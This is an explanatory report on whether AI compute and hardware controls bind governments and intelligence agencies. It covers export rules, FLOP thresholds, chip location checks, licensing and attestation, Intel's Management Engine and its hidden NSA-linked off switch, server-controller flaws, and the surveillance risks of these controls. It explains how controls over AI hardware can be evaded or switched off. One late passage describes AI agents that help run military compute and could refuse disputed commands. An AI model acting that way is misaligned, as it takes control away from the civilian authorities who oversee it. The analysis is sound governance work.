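# Do compute and hardware controls on AI bind governments and intelligence agencies?

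## The controls, and what it means for them to bind a government

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Since 2022, governments have restricted exports of advanced chips, passed laws that impose duties once compute reaches a certain number of operations, and started to consider chips that report their own location.

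Nearly all of these controls target companies and foreign rivals. But governments run AI too, and intelligence agencies already carry out mass surveillance and cyberattacks, which appear on most lists of AI risks. Whether hardware controls bind those agencies, or only give them new ways to watch everyone else, depends on details such as the wording of a definition or who holds a cryptographic key.

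### Why hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, sets out the argument that later papers start from. It compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of an AI system. Anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model and send it abroad in minutes, but chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop at a border and inspectors can count. The most capable models need tens of thousands of them, housed in large data centres whose power consumption is hard to hide.

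Compute is also easy to measure. An Nvidia H100, the main chip in AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at peak. Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a former US reporting requirement.

A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Data-centre AI chips were roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule can cover them without affecting phones and laptops. The concentration may not last. O'Gara, Kulp and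 colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had begun to design their own chips, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warned that the period in which a few manufacturers could build controls into every advanced chip is getting shorter.

### Three kinds of control

Export restrictions limit who may receive a chip. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that grants export licences, has widened the rules several times. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips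 will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around the limits on shipment by renting the same chips remotely. The controls are weakest after a sale, because officials have no reliable way of learning who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

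Compute thresholds impose legal duties on developers based on the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models of biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both schemes relied on the developer's own figure, and Ansari points out that neither included an independent technical means of checking it.

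Hardware-enabled mechanisms put the rule into the chip or its low-level software. CNAS gives three examples. A chip can answer a signal from a server, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. It can restrict fast communication to a fixed number of other chips, which keeps anyone from wiring thousands of them together for a large training run. Or it can require a digital licence that expires after a certain amount of work. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may attach to this year's defence authorisation, would require some method of tracking chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The twenty mechanisms that Ansari surveys vary widely in readiness. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, but a tamper-resistant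 counter of operations inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough to matter.

### Who holds the key

All of these mechanisms rest on a few ideas from computer security, which CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) illustrates with a familiar device, the iPhone. An iPhone will not install an app that Apple has not authorised, and it will not start up if its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, has been altered.

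The check uses a matched pair of very large numbers. Apple keeps one, the signing key, secret. The other, the public key, is stored inside the phone in memory that nobody can rewrite. When Apple approves a piece of software, it uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of digits that fits only that exact software. The phone tests the signature against the public key. If someone has changed a single character of the software or signed it with a different key, the test fails and the software does not run. Even the phone's owner cannot overrule the test, but Apple can make the phone accept new software by signing it.

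A licence for an AI chip would work the same way. A regulator or manufacturer signs a permit that names one chip and an amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used up that amount. In attestation, the chip sends information to a distant party. It uses a secret key stored inside it to sign statements about itself, such as which firmware it is running or how many operations it has performed, so that the recipient can be sure which chip they came from. Google already checks the chips in its data centres like this. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the scheme fails if the owner can read the key out of the chip, because a second device with the same key could then sign statements as that chip from anywhere.

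Mathematics cannot settle who should hold the keys. CNAS puts Apple's security module in the same broad family as the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency (NSA) design of the 1990s with a built-in back door to private data, and argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no back door and no secret monitoring. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disagrees when it comes to systems that inspect computations to catch misuse. It argues that such a system would be at best a government-mandated security hole in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a means of watching all the computing done on them. CNAS has the stronger argument about particular designs, because a chip that reports only its rough distance from a server does not reveal what is being computed on it. But much of what a chip reports depends on firmware, and whoever can sign new firmware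 can replace a modest check with one that reports more.

### A tool of the state, or a restraint on it

Hardware controls can give a state power over other people without limiting the state itself. A regulator that holds the signing key for chip licences has power over everyone who owns a chip that needs one, but it could sign as many licences as it liked for its own machines.

The controls can also restrain the state, but only if somebody else holds a key, reads the attestations or can go to court over them. Sastry and colleagues sketch one version, in which a very large training run starts only after several parties have signed for it, and compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. Another precedent comes from arms control, where negotiators have worked with "information barriers", instruments that reveal just enough about a warhead for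 an inspector to confirm that a country is keeping its word. A control that works very well against smugglers or companies may not restrain the state at all, so its success against them is not evidence that it would work against a ministry of defence.

For the second job there is a test with four parts. A control binds a state actor, meaning a government body, its armed forces or intelligence agencies, or contractors working on their behalf, only if:

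1. the text of the control covers that actor;
2. someone outside the actor can see a breach;
3. someone can impose a consequence;
4. the actor cannot switch the control off.

Missing any one of these is enough for a control to fail, and each has failed, or plainly could.

The most common gap is in what the rules cover. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that suppliers market exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across the jurisdictions it surveyed.

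The same survey left defence out of its counts because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists, let alone whether someone has broken it.

According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the export rule of November 2026. If an American intelligence agency shipped chips in breach of such a rule, BIS would be the office to act, and both BIS and the agency answer to the president. A penalty is conceivable, but it would require one part of the executive to punish another, or a court or Congress to intervene.

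Some controls can also be switched off. Intel's chipsets contain a management processor, a small separate computer that runs beneath the operating system, and Intel added a setting for an NSA programme that turns most of it off. Legal controls can be reversed too. A president created the American reporting duty of 2023 with a signature, and a later president ended it the same way. A state may also break the mechanism in a chip that it owns. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these mechanisms do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and an intelligence agency fits that description.

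A court, parliamentary committee or chip supplier in the same country could count as "outside the actor" if it has access and some independence. A control that falls short on one criterion can still be useful. If an agency can evade a rule only by building a secret data centre, the rule makes evasion slow and expensive. But it does not bind the agency in the sense used here, because the agency can still choose to build one.

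### The early warnings

Sastry and colleagues made the case for compute governance, but also called it a "double-edged sword" that could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They argued that people now do most things using computers, so records of computing can reveal almost anything, and requiring cloud companies to report their customers' usage could expose individuals as well as trade secrets. They also observed that control over computing was still fairly widely spread in 2024, and that central authority over large stocks of it would give officials a way to suppress dissent and companies a reason to capture the regulator. They thought remote off-switches might be justified only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high, partly because an attacker could seize the switch.

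The paper also proposes remedies. Rules should apply only to industrial-scale AI computing. Chips might one day report a single bit of information, showing only whether they comply. Statutes should provide for judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. These are sensible limits on a regulator, but they would not bring an army's own training run under the rules. The paper's list of risks mentions military data centres only to note that they may be particularly sensitive to disclosure, and the paper predicts that small specialised systems for military use would need a different kind of governance.

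Later work has addressed the warning about surveillance more than the question of whether the state itself would submit to the controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues cite Sastry and colleagues on the dangers of centralised control and want limits on who may see a chip's reports and act on them. They also argue that designers can build in protections against government misuse, and that the added harm is unclear anyway, since authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns countries where surveillance is already pervasive and applies less to a country where officials still need a warrant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours strong international controls, lists as an open research question how a coalition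 of governments could verify that on-chip mechanisms contain no back doors.

The most recent contribution, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), examines the reverse problem of whether civilian authorities could still enforce their orders when armed forces depend on computing infrastructure that AI agents help operate. In that setting, the functions that make compute useful for governing others threaten the government itself. Whoever keeps the records can become the only source of truth, one that the state cannot check, and whoever enforces the limits can refuse a disputed command.

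## Management processors inside computers, and the NSA's switch for turning one off

Most computers already contain a management processor, which helps start the machine and in some models lets an administrator control it remotely. The computer's owner did not write the processor's firmware and usually cannot inspect it. Tracking and licensing functions for AI chips would run in the same kind of firmware, so the history of management processors gives some idea of who gets access to such firmware and who can switch it off.

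### What these processors can reach

Since 2008, Intel has built its Management Engine into almost all of its chipsets, the companion chips that connect the main processor to disks, network and other devices. Intel now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security Technical White Paper* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a 32-bit processor, derived from Intel's old 486 design, with its own memory and operating system. It loads firmware into other parts of the machine, which cannot start without it. It also protects keys for disk encryption and copyrighted video, and checks that the start-up software is authentic.

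Active Management Technology (AMT) is a remote administration feature that runs on the engine, and people often confuse the two. With AMT, a company's IT staff can see a PC's screen, use its keyboard and switch it on or off over the network. AMT works even when the PC is off, as long as it has power and a network connection. Intel does not support AMT on consumer models or servers, according to Gehler and colleagues. So home laptops and AI servers built around Intel processors have the engine but not AMT.

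Intel and outside researchers describe the engine's reach differently. Gehler and colleagues write that it can use "a limited number of interfaces", including the wired and wireless network, and that it keeps a protected region of main memory for itself. In *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, Positive Technologies, a Moscow security company that has studied the engine for years, describes its access to memory and to hardware holding user data as unrestricted. Both can be right, since Intel is describing what the firmware is supposed to do and the researchers are describing what the hardware would let it do. The researchers' description matters more to anyone worried about surveillance, because new firmware could do things the present firmware does not.

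Only Intel can approve that firmware. It keeps the signing keys in a secured facility and replaces them with each major generation. The chip's permanent memory holds a fingerprint of the matching public key. An owner can install Intel's updates but cannot replace the firmware with their own, and Intel offers no official way to turn the engine off.

AMD's counterpart, the Platform Security Processor, has been in nearly all AMD processors since 2013. It is a small Arm core that runs AMD-signed firmware before the main cores start. It can access main memory and handles encryption keys, but it is not meant for remote administration. In late 2017 some motherboard makers began to offer a setting to disable it, but the setting can disable it only partly because the main processor needs this core to start.

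Servers have a more powerful device, the baseboard management controller. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, says it works separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down. HD Moore, a security researcher who has studied these controllers since 2013, calls them an always-on server attached to your server. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) explains that the controller has its own processor, memory and storage. It runs whenever the server is connected to power. Companies with thousands of servers need it to restart crashed machines or reinstall their operating systems remotely.

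The controller may have its own network port or share the server's. Some controllers can also read the server's main memory, as researchers demonstrated in 2019 on widely used models from HPE and Dell. On the HPE model, the operating system could not detect the reads. One team used this access to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked.

Unlike Intel's engine, a server controller accepts commands from the owner, who has an administrator account on it and can put it on a separate network. Few owners could do without the controller. Server makers usually supply and sign its firmware, though a large operator can build its own from OpenBMC, an open-source project.

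Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, contain control processors too. The main one, the GPU System Processor, starts and manages the chip, which Nvidia's driver used to do from the server's main processor. The GPU accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. This processor can reach the GPU's own memory, which holds a model and its data during training, and any of the server's memory that the server opens to the GPU. It has no network port, so any report it sent would have to go through the server. On some older models the owner could turn the processor off with a driver setting, but the driver for Nvidia's Blackwell generation requires it.

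### The High Assurance Platform setting

In August 2017 three Positive Technologies researchers, Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, found a way to turn most of Intel's engine off. They had already spent a long time reconstructing the unpublished tables that Intel used to compress the engine's code. As Ermolov and Goryachy recount in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, the discovery came when they noticed a field called "reserve_hap" in configuration software that Intel supplies to motherboard makers. A comment beside it read "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". They searched the web and linked the name to an NSA programme for trusted computers.

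The field controlled a single bit in the computer's flash memory. When the researchers set the bit to one and started the computer, Intel's diagnostic tool showed "Alt Disable Mode", and the engine no longer responded to the operating system.

They then traced the cause to the engine's startup, which happens in stages. An early module sets up the clocks and power supply, confirms that the main processor has started, and waits for a signal that main memory is ready. It then normally launches the rest of the engine's programs, but with the HAP bit set, it enters a loop instead and handles only events such as a restart or shutdown. The researchers found no code that could take the engine out of that loop.

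The engine is therefore not completely off. Its permanent start-up code, its kernel and the early module still run every time the computer starts, and the main processor could not start without them. The setting stops the programs that would load later, including AMT on machines that have it. This removes most of the code that an attacker could exploit, but it does not protect against flaws in the part that still runs. In November 2017, three months after the discovery, Intel confirmed a flaw in that part, and computers with the HAP bit set were still vulnerable to it. The researchers noticed that the setting changes a value in Boot Guard, the feature that checks start-up software, but could not find out what the change did.

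Intel confirmed the connection with the government programme. It told the researchers that it sometimes modifies features for "customers with specialized requirements", and that equipment manufacturers had requested this change because a customer of theirs was evaluating the High Assurance Platform. Intel said it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* carried the same statement. Because of Intel's confirmation, the finding does not rest solely on the word of Positive Technologies, which the US Treasury later put under sanctions, alleging that it had helped Russian intelligence.

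Intel did not name the customer or say that the NSA had asked for the switch. But the switch went to a buyer taking part in a US government programme, and Intel neither offered nor disclosed it to ordinary buyers. That December, Dell's website listed laptops with the option "ME Inoperable". Dell said that the listing was a mistake and that it had sold such machines for some time, though not to the general public. The laptops were for military, government and intelligence customers.

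Ordinary buyers got the setting only because outsiders found it. The developers of me_cleaner, a free program that strips down the engine's firmware, soon added support for it, and small laptop makers such as Purism and System76 began selling machines with the engine mostly disabled.

The NSA broke no rule by turning off the Management Engine, because no law required its computers to run it, and a security agency has good reason to remove software it does not need. The case is relevant to AI hardware controls because the off switch was easy to hide, being one undocumented bit in a mass-produced chip. Intel added it because a valued group of customers wanted it, and outsiders learned of it only after difficult reverse engineering. A chip that reported its location or counted its operations could have a similar bit, and a foreign government or a court could not easily tell.

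### Flaws and break-ins

Attackers have abused management processors many times, mostly through ordinary bugs and careless configuration. In May 2017 Intel confirmed a flaw in AMT, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could give an attacker remote control of a machine on which AMT was active. The following month researchers described how a hacking group called PLATINUM had carried stolen documents out of its victims' networks through one of AMT's normal communication channels, which bypasses the operating system and its firewall. This did not require a flaw in AMT, but it worked only on machines where the channel was switched on.

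AMT is now a small part of the problem, at least on the public internet. When Moore scanned the internet for remote management devices in 2026, 126,151 addresses responded, though more than a fifth were decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. Only 15 of the 126,151 were Intel AMT, while about 84,000 were server controllers. The scan could not count machines inside company networks, where AMT is more likely to be in use.

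The engine beneath AMT has also had flaws, and some are hard to repair. Intel (2020) described a fault in the hardware that should protect the engine's memory. Intel issued firmware workarounds, but it could not fix the permanent start-up code in chips it had already sold, because that code cannot be patched. More recent flaws have been less serious. One that Intel published in August 2025 required an attacker to already have privileged access to the computer, and its entry in GCVE's public vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-20037* (2025), recorded no exploitation at that time.

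Server controllers have a worse record. In 2013 researchers published basic weaknesses in IPMI, the main protocol for accessing them. By 2018 criminals were using controllers to spread ransomware. In 2021 analysts found iLOBleed, malware that had been in HPE controllers since about 2020. It could wipe the server's disks on command, and when an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, it faked the update and remained in place. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove this kind of malware, because the controller's software is stored on a separate memory chip.

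In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in a server controller to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (CISA 2025). The flaw was in MegaRAC, firmware made by AMI, and SecurityWeek reported that it affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. An attacker could take full control without a password, install malware and even damage the motherboard. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first server controller flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but CISA based its listing on evidence of real attacks. CISA did not name the attackers.

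A binding CISA directive gave civilian federal agencies about three weeks to install the fix. These directives do not apply to national security systems, or to certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. So even a rule for repairing management processors exempts some systems at the agencies that would be hardest to bind by other means.

Two separate scans in 2026 found that little had changed since 2013. Lava, a data-centre security company, found 36,872 controllers that anyone on the internet could reach through IPMI, as Plumb (2026) reported in the trade publication Network World. About two-thirds gave out a scrambled copy of a password, so an attacker could take their time guessing the original. Moore counted 40,634 addresses that responded to IPMI, and 24,129 of them gave out the same information. The two counts are close enough to be convincing. Lava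 also says that attackers are exploiting the weakness now, but the company is the only source for that claim.

Moore then examined the firmware itself and confirmed 123 vulnerabilities, which he grouped into draft advisories covering eight vendors. Most had no fix when he presented them that August. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login that required no password. Moore told the audience that the controllers were "effectively a sanctioned backdoor to whatever your real hardware is". He meant that owners knowingly install this access and then fail to protect it, not that a spy agency had planted it.

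Moore's method may matter as much as his results. He used AI language models to take apart 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and in one month the models processed 38 billion tokens, or fragments of text. A small company can now do work that once needed a team of specialists for each product. An intelligence agency can do the same work with a larger budget, and it does not have to publish what it finds.

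These flaws would undermine AI hardware controls in two ways. An outsider who gets into a server controller could watch or sabotage a training run, even if the rules bar them from seeing its data. A state that owns the hardware could use similar flaws to make its machines send false reports. The management firmware in today's servers is poor, so controls that depend on it would be poor too.

### Is there a backdoor?

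The best-known public accusation came from China. On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, which CNN (2024), carrying a Reuters report, described as an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state, called for a government security review of Intel's products. Intel had reason to take the call seriously because China's cyberspace regulator had barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, the year before. Intel had even more to lose than Micron. According to the association, in 2022 Intel held about 91 percent of China's market for servers with x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD.

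Much of the complaint concerned product quality, such as crashes in recent desktop processors and flaws that could leak data between programs. The association also accused Intel of monitoring users under the pretext of remote management. As evidence, the full text published by Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, cites a known flaw in server controllers and an Intel server board whose firmware included web software from 2014. These are evidence of poor maintenance but do not show that anyone was monitoring users.

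The backdoor charge relied on the HAP setting. The association argued that if the NSA could switch the engine off on its own machines while everyone else's kept running, the agency would have an ideal environment for surveillance, in which it alone was protected and everybody else was "running naked".

The association was right about the unequal treatment, but its conclusion does not follow, because the HAP bit turns functions off and gives nobody access to another person's computer. An agency with a secret way into the engine would want it disabled on its own machines, but so would an agency that was only worried about bugs, so the setting does not help decide between the two explanations. The setting was also no longer exclusive by 2024, since the method had been public for seven years.

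Intel replied briefly that product safety and quality were its top priorities, that it obeyed local law, and that it would work with the authorities to clear up any concerns. The longer version of the reply, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' report *Cyber Security Association of China calls for cybersecurity review of Intel products* (2024), does not mention the HAP setting. Intel has denied on earlier occasions that it puts backdoors in its products.

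There is other evidence that the NSA regards management processors as a danger to American systems. In June 2023 it published advice with CISA on securing server controllers, and Neal Ziring, technical director of its cybersecurity directorate, said in a press release from the NSA (2023) that owners often overlook the controllers' defences. This makes the defensive explanation for the HAP setting more plausible. It does not rule out the other explanation, because the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and a flaw that threatens American servers can also be used against servers elsewhere.

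No public evidence shows that an intelligence agency placed a backdoor in Intel's engine, AMD's security processor, Nvidia's control processors or the standard firmware of a server controller. The closest thing to a specific allegation is a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek report that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips with access to the management controller to Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has produced one of the chips in public. There is better evidence that agencies attack individual machines at this level. An NSA catalogue that leaked in 2013 listed implants that operators would install in the start-up firmware of chosen Dell and HP servers.

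Positive Technologies' research offers some reassurance that the versions of Intel's engine it studied contain no deliberate backdoor. The company unpacked much of the engine's code, had no reason to protect the NSA, and published serious flaws without reporting a deliberate backdoor. It has even called the engine's security design highly reliable. There is much less reassurance about AMD's and Nvidia's firmware, which outsiders have examined less. The lack of evidence also cannot settle whether a particular bug was accidental, because a well-made backdoor would look like an accident.

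A government would not need to plant anything in advance, though. Intel can sign new firmware for an engine that is already inside most of the world's PCs and servers, and a state with enough legal power over Intel could try to make it sign a special version for a particular target. The state would still have to install that version on the machine. Computer makers, rather than Intel, deliver the engine's updates to users, so the state would need a second company's help, a break-in, or a few minutes alone with the computer.

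## How tracking and licensing on AI chips could be used for surveillance

Proposals for tracking and licensing AI chips differ greatly in how much they would reveal. An official who knows only that a chip is somewhere in South-East Asia learns almost nothing about its owner, but a processor that inspects all data entering and leaving the chip could expose all of the owner's work. The risk depends on what the chip sends and to whom, what the recipient can work out from it, and whether the recipient can also slow or stop the chip.

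### Location from signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

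The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response, but has no practical way to make it look closer. The signature stops another device near the server from responding in the chip's place, unless someone has copied the key.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Singapore. If a chip replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds, that is good evidence that it is not in China. Even Hainan, in China's far south, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would prove little, because Guangzhou is within 1,000 km of Hanoi. Near a border, regulators would need more servers and shorter delays. A chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. Tim Fist, a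 former engineer, expects the method to show which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*.

A country name alone reveals little about anyone, but the server also receives the chip's identity, the time of its reply and the internet address the reply came from, and an official could look the chip up in a register. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single organisation should know the intended location of every chip, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET expects the system to produce leads for inspectors to follow up in person.

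Investigators need such a register so that they have something to compare a chip's location with. It would also list who owns large-scale AI computing and where they keep it. An official could see that a newspaper group had bought 500 chips, or that a company had started moving its machines abroad. Often the register would name only a cloud company, and the official would need that company's customer records to find out who was renting the chips.

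Alphabet reportedly uses a similar technique to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This raises no question of surveillance, because Alphabet both owns the chips and receives the data.

Some proposals would combine location checks, which cannot disable a chip by themselves, with a way to do so. In 2025, according to Reuters, Illinois congressman Bill Foster was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location reports could help deactivate chips found in countries under export controls.

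### Attestation and metering

Attestation sends more information than a location check does. In the form already in use, the chip signs fingerprints of its firmware and settings. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. Nvidia runs a service that compares these fingerprints with the expected values to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. The check reveals which chip it is and which firmware it runs, but nothing about the customer's data. Still, a list of machines with outdated firmware would be useful to anyone who wanted to break into them.

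With workload attestation, a chip would also sign statements about which model it had trained, on what data and by what method. It could send fingerprints of the files instead of the files themselves, so that the recipient could not read a document it did not already have. But an official with a copy of a leaked archive could compute its fingerprint and search the chips' reports to check whether any had trained on it. In the simplest version, changing one comma in the archive would prevent a match.

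Metering counts the operations that chips perform. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could work when thousands of chips train one model and pass each other intermediate results. Each chip would attach a signed "receipt" showing how much computation had gone into the result. Adding up the receipts, back to the start of training, would give the total for the finished model. A regulator would need only a signed statement that the model with a certain fingerprint used fewer than, say, 10^25 operations. Receipts could also show that a set of chips had done no AI work in a given month.

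How much a meter reveals depends on how often someone reads it. One yes-or-no answer per model reveals very little, but from daily totals a regulator or a rival could tell when a project had begun and when it had stalled, even without knowing anything about its content. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations on a full day of work and almost none on an idle day.

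### Licences that run out

A chip with an expiring licence might send no data, because its owner can get a signed permit from the issuer and carry it to a machine with no internet connection. The issuer still learns when the owner asks for each renewal. If each permit covers a fixed amount of computation, those dates show how heavily the owner uses the chip.

The issuer's power to refuse to renew a chip's permit is a bigger worry than anything the issuer learns. It can turn a chip off by letting the permit lapse, without reaching the chip over a network. It could also make the next permit conditional on the owner handing over a customer list or a copy of the server's logs. The issuer could therefore press owners to report even if their chips had no reporting function, and an owner whose business depended on thousands of such chips would find it hard to say no.

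### FlexHEG and rules that can change

Petrie and colleagues propose combining these functions in one device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a second, secure processor. All data and instructions would pass through the secure processor, which could also read part of the chip's internal state. It could block an instruction, or encrypt a trained model so that only approved chips could run it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

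The rules would be in the secure processor's firmware, so that governments could change them as AI changed. Petrie and colleagues suggest limits on the size of training runs, compulsory safety tests, and proof that a developer has not used certain kinds of data. Several authorised parties would have to sign each update. Chips could stop working unless updated every three months or so, to prevent owners from keeping an old version with weaker rules.

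The device is supposed to report very little. It would check most rules locally, and the owner could review any data it sent out. If it worked as described, a regulator could enforce a limit on training runs without learning who was training what. This would protect privacy much better than sending inspectors to read the logs.

The device needs access to everything it checks. A processor that can confirm that a developer has not trained a model on recipes for nerve gas can also confirm that the developer has not trained it on reports of a massacre. Under one proposed feature, an outside party would supply an encrypted test, the secure processor would run it on the model, and only the result would come out. The model's owner would know that the test had taken place but not what was in it. Petrie and colleagues want this so that developers cannot train their models to pass. A government could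 use the same feature to identify and block models that criticise it.

In 2024 FlexHEG was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues expected development to take several years and did not know whether even the best enclosures could keep out a nation state. A demonstration version was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but it was not meant to be fully secure.

### The dispute over the H20

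On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20, a chip designed to fit within American export limits. The US government had agreed weeks earlier to let H20 sales to China resume. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in chips, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

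Nvidia answered the following week with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips had any of these and said they never should. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the NSA's Clipper chip as a warning. It distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature.

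The post makes a good case against secret off switches but offers little against location checks, which need neither secrecy nor an off switch. American campaigners for chip tracking say working prototypes already run on H100s and chips already send out temperature and power data. They also say the Chip Security Act would let companies choose other methods, such as on-site audits. The denial also concerns Nvidia's present products. Because the company signs its chips' firmware, it could write a version that slowed them down, although someone would still have to install it.

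A week after the post, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The sources said the shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with chips from Nvidia and AMD. The trackers were separate devices, hidden in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, and did not use the chips. This method has some privacy advantages over a tracking function in every chip. Officials have to choose a shipment, and the tracking ends when the battery runs out or someone finds the device. A function in every chip would also track owners whom nobody suspects, for as long as they used the chip.

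### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced its own location function, as part of software that helps customers monitor large numbers of chips and spot failing ones. Nvidia said the service was optional and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology. The software could still indicate which country a chip was in, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It measures the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and PC Guide says this is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. The software cannot disable a chip, and Nvidia said "There is no kill switch" in a statement that Wccftech quoted from Reuters.

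The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects much more than location. A program on the customer's server sends Nvidia's cloud service figures on how busy each chip is and how heavily it is using its memory. Converge Digest notes that Nvidia has published the program's source code, so customers can check what it sends. They cannot check what Nvidia does with the figures. The figures would show which customers were short of capacity and which had idle machines, which is valuable information for Nvidia as their chip supplier. They might also reveal the type of work, since a long training run keeps chips steadily busy, while demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls over the day.

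On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

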